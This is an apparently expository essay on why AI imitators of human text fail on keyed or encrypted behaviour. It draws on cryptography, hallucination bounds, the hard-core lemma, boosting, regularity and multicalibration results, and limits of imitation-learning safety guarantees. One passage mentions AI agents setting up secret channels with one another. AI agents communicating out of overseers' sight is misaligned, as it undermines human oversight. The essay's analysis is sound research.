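Choosing its own questions can also help a learner that doesn't see the official's working. For each of the 100 facts, it could show him an applicant for whom only that fact is true, repeat this 15 times, and take the majority decision. That takes 1,500 decisions, or 75 working days. This method works only if his mistakes are independent, which they might not be if he notices that he is seeing the same applicant again.

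With Blocki's image map, an interviewer who varied only the last image could recover the whole map from about 100 challenges. But choosing the questions doesn't help with the clerk, because cryptographers design ciphers like AES to withstand attackers who can choose which messages get encrypted.

| What the imitator gets | Official, ten facts out of 100 | Image map, 100 images | Clerk with AES |
|---|---|---|---|
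| Answers to random questions | 200 decisions and about 10 hours of computing | 10,000 answers and about a day of computing | No feasible method known |
| The working as well | about 20 decisions | about 100 answers | one block |
| Answers to chosen questions | about 1,500 decisions | about 100 answers | No feasible method known |
| The key | nothing left to learn | nothing left to learn | nothing left to learn |

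### How much working people record

The records contain many written-out steps for methods that people teach, such as arithmetic, bookkeeping and proof. Guerzhoy points out that people also do long calculations on paper, but people throw most of that paper away. They have little reason to write down the steps of decisions they make in their heads, and someone with a secret rule has a good reason not to. The steps are therefore most likely to be missing where an imitator would need them most.

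Recorded working can also be incomplete or false. A published proof usually omits failed attempts. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but when asked why, nobody mentioned position. An imitator could easily learn the preference from the choices, but the stated reasons would not help it. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), which studies parity learned from partly false steps, suggests that many false steps may spoil the working a model learns to produce.

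If people leave their thoughts out of what they write, a model might be able to supply them. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe written text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages from mathematical web pages. They then further trained a small language model on both the passages and the inferred thoughts, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

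| Training text | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| About 17 times as much original text, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning, also by GPT-4o-mini | 19.4% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

The inferred thoughts helped more than a large amount of extra human text. But the paraphrases alone achieved about 70% of the improvement over the repeated pages, so much of the improvement may come from knowledge and reasoning that GPT-4o-mini added. In a second experiment, the small model started with some of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. It wrote four versions for each passage and tended to keep those that were simple and made the passage easier to predict. Retraining on these improved the model for at least three rounds, which suggests that it doesn't need a stronger teacher at every stage.

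Ruan and colleagues call the inferred thoughts a proxy for the human ones, and the test scores don't show that they resemble what the writers were thinking. The scores also measure how well the model solves problems, not how well it predicts people. Most importantly, inferring thoughts takes computation. A model that tried to reconstruct the official's margin notes from his verdicts would first have to find his ten facts, and one that tried to reconstruct how somebody produced a product of two large primes would have to factor it. The method can recover steps that a capable reader could work out, but it doesn't remove the computational hardness.

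### A diary in cipher

Suppose a woman writes a page of 1,000 characters in her diary every evening and encrypts it with AES, always using the same 128-bit key. An imitator has 300 of the encrypted pages. They contain enough information to identify her key, but the imitator has no feasible way to find it.

If the imitator only has to match diarists in general, it can start a diary of its own. It picks a random key, makes up a person and a day, writes the page and encrypts it with public AES code. These steps are all easy, and the result is as genuine as any other encrypted diary because anyone with the key can read it.

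If the imitator has to match this woman, its next page has to make sense when decrypted with her key. A feasible imitator can't write such a page, except by luck or by copying an old one. It also can't predict the page she does write. Its excess loss on that page is about seven bits per character, as on any encrypted English.

Whether an imitation succeeds also depends on who checks it. A reader without her key can't tell one of her pages from a page encrypted with another key, or even from a page of random bytes. But her executor, who has the key, would spot the forgery at once.

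The same distinction applies to her past. An imitator of people in general can invent a childhood holiday, but an imitator of this woman has to describe the one she actually had. That holiday is computationally hard to learn about if she described it on an earlier encrypted page, but if she has never mentioned it, the imitator simply lacks the information. Missing information is also the more likely reason for the weak results of digital twins.

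Imitating the population can be easier than imitating one diarist, but only when the imitator starts a new diary, because then it doesn't need her key. When it continues her 300 pages, only one key remains possible, so a perfect model of all diarists would make the same forecast for the next page as a perfect model of her. A language model's training score comes almost entirely from continuing texts that particular people began.

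Even an imitator of the new diary needs private state, such as hidden notes or a file. It has to use the same key on the second page as on the first, and it can't feasibly recover the key from what it has already written. The work needed to do without private state roughly doubles with every bit of the secret, and this secret has 128 bits. Developers could build a fixed key into the model, which the framework of Arnon and colleagues allows, but then all its diaries would share that key, whereas real diarists have different keys. Arnon and colleagues see a possible benefit in this need for private state, because AI agents with little of it would find it harder to set up secret channels with one another.

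### Arguing about the same task

The case for easiness is strong if the imitator models people in general, has read the textbooks, can keep hidden notes and starts its own texts. If it invents an official, it can give him any ten facts it likes and doesn't have to discover anyone's real rule. A defender of hardness can reply that the imitator still has to learn what kinds of rules officials use and how often they use each. If people use methods they never write down, or if the record mixes several people's methods unpredictably, the invented officials may differ systematically from real ones. This is a reasonable worry, but nobody has identified a common method of this kind.

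If they instead discuss a named person, and the imitator sees only that person's answers, imitation can be infeasible, as the diarist and the clerk show. The best reply is that most people's private rules are far easier to break than AES. Anne Lister, a Yorkshire landowner who died in 1840, wrote roughly a sixth of her diary in her own code. Each symbol stood for a letter, so two men were able to work out the code in the 1890s by guessing a few letters. When an imitator fails to match a named person, it is usually because the person never revealed some fact.

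A defender of hardness can answer that people may change their behaviour once imitators become good. Some families already agree on a secret word in case a caller with a cloned voice asks for money. An imitator who has never heard the word lacks only information, and the word stops being secret once somebody overhears it. A family that expected eavesdroppers would do better with a keyed function that gives a new answer to every challenge. The family would then have adopted hard-to-learn behaviour because somebody was trying to imitate them.

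## Where an imitator's errors would concentrate

If families did start answering challenges with a keyed function, an imitator trained on their calls would still learn when a challenge comes, how many digits the answer has and what the caller says next. It would get only the digits wrong. Other behaviour that is computationally hard to learn would cause the same kind of error, so an imitator might do very well on average and still fail almost every time in a few situations.

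### Guessing at the right odds

An imitator that can't work out a keyed answer does best to spread its probability evenly over the answers that look equally likely. Suppose there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 such answers. An even spread gives a log loss of 17 bits. If the imitator instead puts half its probability on one answer and spreads the rest evenly, its loss falls to 1 bit when that answer is right and rises to 18 bits when it is wrong, but the answer is right only once in 131,072 times. Training that reduces log loss therefore stops the imitator from favouring one answer.

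Fortnow's theorem makes this precise for the output of a pseudorandom generator. His proof uses the model as a test of randomness. Let the generator produce strings of n bits, and let d(x) be the model's loss on a string x minus the loss from uniform guessing, which is n.

1. Suppose the model does at least as well as uniform guessing on the generator's output. Then the average of d over that output is zero or less.
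2. Anyone with the model can compute d(x) quickly. If its average were noticeably higher on truly random strings, d would distinguish them from the generator's output, which no feasible test can do. So the average on random strings is at most a negligible amount above zero.
3. On random strings, no forecast beats uniform guessing, so the average of d can't be below zero there. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the model, so the model must be almost exactly uniform.

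The second step requires a limit on how large the model's loss can get. Neural networks normally have such a limit because their last step, the softmax, gives every token at least a small probability. Without the limit, Fortnow can still show that no event has a noticeably different probability under the model than under uniform guessing.

When each string comes from a fresh random seed, the theorem covers every feasible model, whatever its weights and however its developers found them. It doesn't cover the clerk, whose fixed key could be stored in a model's weights, but a trained imitator has to guess in his case too.

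The best feasible forecast for the woman who chose between tea and coffee with a keyed function was a 75% chance of tea. Such a forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. Fortnow sees this as a strength of machine learning, because a model that has to express whatever it can't compute as a probability can still learn everything else.

### Guesses that read like knowledge

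A language model writes text by drawing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Even if those probabilities reflect the right amount of uncertainty, the text won't show it. An imitator of the clerk prints one ciphertext with no sign of doubt, because the clerk never expressed any.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out how often guesses like this must be false. They compare producing an answer with the easier task of judging one. In the judging task, half the answers are right and half are random wrong ones. Any language model can do this task if we count it as accepting an answer whenever it gives that answer a probability above a certain threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. They prove that

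rate of false answers ≥ 2 × (error rate at judging) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's answers pass the threshold and how often people's answers do.

Suppose a model is asked to decrypt a ciphertext, and there are a million possible messages. The valid responses are the right message and "I don't know". Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. If the model classifies at most 50.5% of them correctly and δ is 1%, at least 98% of its responses must be false.

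A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". But the people in this example hold the key and always give the right message, so a model that declined would imitate them badly. In the formula, δ would be close to 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing. If the people in the records declined 70% of the time, a calibrated imitator would also decline 70% of the time and make up an answer the other 30%. The imitator gives false answers because the people it imitates know something it can't work out.

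Developers can train a model to decline to answer more often, but this makes its imitation less faithful. Kalai and colleagues argue that most current tests discourage declining, because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is one point for a threshold of 50% and nine for 90%. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of decrypting a message correctly would then score much better by declining, but it would have to recognise that it was unlikely to answer correctly.

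### A hard core of situations

Ciphertext is easy to recognise because it looks like nothing else people write. Other hard cases may look just like easy ones.

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo proved a result about where errors concentrate, now known as the *hard-core lemma*. Suppose there are a million situations in which a person says yes or no, and every small circuit (a fast program of limited size) gets at least 1% of them wrong. Then there must be one fixed set of situations, the *hard core*, on which every circuit of a somewhat smaller size does barely better than a coin flip. This is true even if different circuits fail on different situations, so that each situation is easy for some circuit.

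Thomas Holenstein showed in 2005 that the hard core's share of all situations is at least twice the error rate. Here that means at least 2% of the million situations, or 20,000. Guessing on 20,000 situations produces about 10,000 errors, which is the 1% we started with. So the hard core can account for all the errors, and a circuit might be perfect everywhere else.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) prove a stronger version that also helps explain where the hard core comes from. A reasonably small circuit can sort the situations into groups such that, within any large enough group, small circuits can't tell which answers are yes and which are no. If a group has 900 yeses and 100 noes, it contributes all 100 noes and 100 randomly chosen yeses to the hard core. A small circuit can only guess on these 200 situations, because it can't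 tell the noes from the yeses. If the behaviour is easy to compute, each group is almost all yes or almost all no, so the groups contribute almost nothing to the hard core.

The best feasible forecast for this group is a 90% chance of yes in each of the 1,000 situations. That forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't identify which 100 answers will be no. An imitator can therefore estimate its error rate for the group without identifying which of its answers are wrong.

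### When only the learner is short of the key

Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma concerns functions that no small circuit can compute. It doesn't apply to the clerk, because a small circuit containing his key computes his ciphertext without errors. Keyed human behaviour therefore has no hard core in the lemma's sense. The lemma is more relevant to a predictor that has to factor a new product in every text, since no key would help with that.

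A similar result for learners comes from *boosting*, a method that Robert Schapire introduced in 1990 for turning a weak learner into a strong one. Klivans and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*, show that Impagliazzo's construction can itself be seen as a boosting algorithm. Boosting works like this:

1. The learner trains on the records and finds a rule that is right somewhat more often than chance.
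2. The booster gives more weight to the records that the rule got wrong, and the learner trains again on the reweighted records.
3. After many rounds, the booster combines all the rules in a weighted vote.

If the learner gets at least 60% of the weighted records right in every round, a standard booster's vote gets fewer than 1% of the records wrong after 231 rounds. If the vote still gets 1% or more wrong, the learner must have scored below 60% in at least one round. The same argument works for 51% with about 23,000 rounds. So when learning fails, some reweighting of the situations leaves the learner close to chance.

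These figures are for the training records. The conclusion extends to new situations if there are enough records to stop the learner from memorising them. Some boosting algorithms also limit the weight of each record, so the difficult reweighting covers a fair share of the situations rather than a handful.

Suppose 2% of the yes-or-no entries in an office's files depend on a secret key and the rest are easy to predict. A learner without the key gets about 1% of all entries wrong. As the booster gives more weight to those errors, the keyed entries make up most of the total weight, and the learner's weighted score falls towards 50%. With the key, it would score 100%. The reweighting shows only where this learner fails on these records, whereas no small circuit can do much better than chance on a hard core in Impagliazzo's sense.

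The same thing would happen if the 2% were coin flips, so boosting can show where an imitator's errors concentrate, but not whether they come from hardness or randomness.

### A tiny average

Suppose a key determines one token in every 100,000, and without the key all 131,072 possible tokens look equally likely. A learner with unlimited computation would predict these tokens perfectly, while a feasible imitator would get almost all of them wrong and lose 17 bits on each. Averaged over the whole text, the imitator's excess loss would be only 17/100,000, or 0.00017 bits per token. That is about 1/14,000 of the 2.4 bits per token that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as the minimum loss for their language models.

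Such a small excess would be hard to detect with an ordinary test. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 bits, a tester would need more than a billion tokens to detect the excess reliably, even knowing the text's true entropy.

The errors add up in longer texts:

| Length of the text | Expected number of keyed tokens | Total excess loss | Chance of at least one wrong keyed token |
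|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.17 bits | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.1 | 1.7 bits | 9.5% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 17 bits | 63% |
| 1 million tokens | 10 | 170 bits | 99.995% |

A letter would usually contain no error of this kind, but an agent that writes a million tokens while doing somebody's job would almost certainly make several. If its output includes the expected ten keyed tokens, its chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2¹⁷⁰.

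The table assumes that keyed tokens occur independently, but real ones would probably come in clumps, because people encrypt whole messages. If they came in runs of 100, there would be one run in every 10 million tokens. The average excess loss would be the same, but only 1% of texts with 100,000 tokens would contain a run. Those texts would each have an excess loss of around 1,700 bits and the rest would have none, so the average over texts would be a poor description of either group.

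### The likely places

The clearest case is responses that depend on a secret key. Many people log in with an app that computes a six-digit code from a secret key and the current time, usually every 30 seconds. Nine codes and their times contain enough information to determine a 160-bit key, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover it. An imitator that has seen thousands of someone's codes therefore still has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the next one. By contrast, the last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by a public formula, so an imitator can learn to produce it.

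Errors are also likely when somebody reveals an earlier commitment. A forecaster may publish the hash of a prediction in January and the prediction itself in December. An imitator writing the December post can produce a sensible prediction, but that prediction won't match the hash unless the possible predictions are few enough to try one by one.

People also state answers before showing how they got them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying its two factors on a blackboard. He reportedly said that finding them had taken "three years of Sundays". A model predicting his lecture would need the factors before the multiplication begins. A modern computer can find factors of this size in a moment, so a model that can do hidden working or run code could find them too. Fortnow argues that these abilities let a network with only about a hundred layers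 carry out any polynomial-time computation. Most answers that people state first, such as the solutions at the start of a worked exercise, are probably easy enough for these abilities to help.

The remaining errors are in texts whose working is easy to compute in one direction but hard in the other. Mazor and colleagues show that these errors depend on the existence of one-way functions. If not even weak one-way functions existed, and a fast program could generate a source of text, then anyone with a good, fast compression program for that source could build a fast next-token model that was almost as good. Such a model would lose very little accuracy when a text gave the answer before the working.

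Rare references to distant private memories are a weaker candidate. A woman's letter may mention the hotel where she stayed 40 years earlier. A predictor that uses only recent text fails on such references, though they are too rare to affect its average performance much. If an earlier letter names the hotel, the predictor only needs a longer memory. If no letter does, the information is usually missing. Like the diarist's holiday, the hotel is computationally hard to learn about only if she left evidence that no feasible learner can use.

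Ordinary gaps in the records probably cause far more false memories than that. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. More data on those people would fix these errors, but not the ones about the login codes.

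### Judges who can't tell the difference

Errors like these are arguably harmless, because an audience loses nothing if an imitation passes every test they could carry out. For example, a film-maker who needs a screen full of ciphertext can use random characters, because no viewer will know the difference.

In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved the *regularity lemma*, a theorem that supports this view. Let g(x) be the probability that a person says yes in situation x, however complicated g may be. Each judge in a chosen class picks out some of the situations and compares how often the person and a simulator say yes in them. The theorem guarantees a simulator h that is only moderately more complex than the judges and that every judge in the class finds almost indistinguishable from the person. If f(x) is 1 for the situations a judge picks out and 0 for the rest, the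 average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over all situations is within a chosen tolerance ε of zero.

We can prove this by building the simulator step by step. At first, the simulator says yes with probability 50% in every situation. If some judge picks out situations where the person says yes more often than the simulator does, we raise that probability by ε in those situations. If the person says yes less often, we lower it by ε. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1/4, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 2,500 for ε = 1%.

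*Multicalibration* is a stronger version of the same idea. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to make predictions fair to many overlapping groups of people. A forecast may be right on average for a group while being too high for some members and too low for others. Multicalibration also requires that, among the members of a group who receive a forecast of 70%, about 70% say yes, and likewise for every other forecast. Casacuberta and colleagues explain that the regularity lemma guarantees only the weaker property, accuracy on average for each group.

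According to *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), the computation needed for multicalibration, the stronger property, must grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, while the regularity lemma needs only polynomial growth. Full multicalibration is therefore infeasible for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The paper proves a guarantee of intermediate strength that needs only polynomial growth.

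### Judges with a key

The regularity lemma guarantees that a good simulator exists, but not that a learner can find it. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that finding one from examples may be hard even if the person's behaviour is easy to compute. For example, if the clerk's judges include all circuits up to a reasonable size, one of them contains his key and can check every ciphertext. A simulator with the key would fool this judge, but we can expect a trained imitator to fool only the judges without the key.

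That exception matters because people usually use keys so that someone else can check the result. The bank's computer calculates the same login code as the customer's phone, and the person who receives the clerk's dispatch decrypts it. Most readers can't detect errors in keyed behaviour, but the person or system relying on it usually can.

Later events can also expose an imitator's error that no test could have detected at the time. When the forecaster's prediction appears, any reader can compute its hash and compare it with the one from January. Similarly, if somebody prints a random number and claims to know its two prime factors, readers may have to believe the claim until they ask for the factors.

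The harmless-error view therefore holds for readers who never get the key or rely on anything that depends on it, but not for passwords, signatures and promises, which are useful only because somebody can check them.

### Guarantees for ideal imitators

These errors also limit what we can infer about real imitators from mathematical guarantees for ideal ones. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved a strong guarantee of this kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and weighs them by the evidence. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives to that action. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

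"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" proves that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it stays unlikely with the imitator, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare. The proof requires the true demonstrator to be among the imitator's hypotheses and puts no limit on the imitator's computing power.

Suppose this imitator takes over from the clerk, with hypotheses that include every possible key. If it is cautious enough for the guarantee to apply, it keeps many keys under consideration. These keys give different ciphertexts for the next message, so the lowest probability any ciphertext has under these keys is close to zero. The imitator therefore asks the clerk. After two or three blocks, only one key fits, and from then on the imitator can do his job perfectly.

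A feasible imitator can't consider 2¹²⁸ keys. Its leading hypotheses all treat ciphertext as random, with every block equally likely, so they agree with one another and the imitator doesn't ask for help. Instead it writes random characters, and the dispatch is almost certain to be unreadable, which would almost never happen with the clerk. The method relies on disagreement between hypotheses to detect ignorance, so it fails when every hypothesis the imitator can feasibly consider misses the same pattern.

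A low average loss doesn't guarantee a low loss in rare situations. If a situation occurs with frequency q, the excess loss within it can be as high as the overall average excess loss divided by q. In the example with one keyed token in 100,000, an average of 0.00017 bits allows an excess loss of 17 bits on each keyed token, which is no better than random guessing. To guarantee less than 0.01 bits on those tokens, the average would have to be below 0.0000001 bits per token, which is far too small to measure.

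Statistical bounds on whole texts have the same weakness. If the total divergence over 1,000 tokens is 0.17 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that the demonstrator's and the imitator's probabilities of any event differ by at most about 24 percentage points. That bound is too loose to rule out a large increase in the probability of a disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a million times. It also weakens as the text gets longer, and at 100,000 tokens it excludes nothing.

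A more limited guarantee could still hold if no feasible judge without secret keys can tell the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's by more than ε. The probability of any event that such a judge could recognise, such as an insulting letter or a wrongly added bill, would then be at most ε higher with the imitator. For an event that must not happen more than once in a million times, ε has to be below one in a million, and the construction behind the regularity lemma then allows up to 250 billion corrections. The guarantee would not cover a rejected login code, because only a judge with the key can tell a wrong code from a right one.
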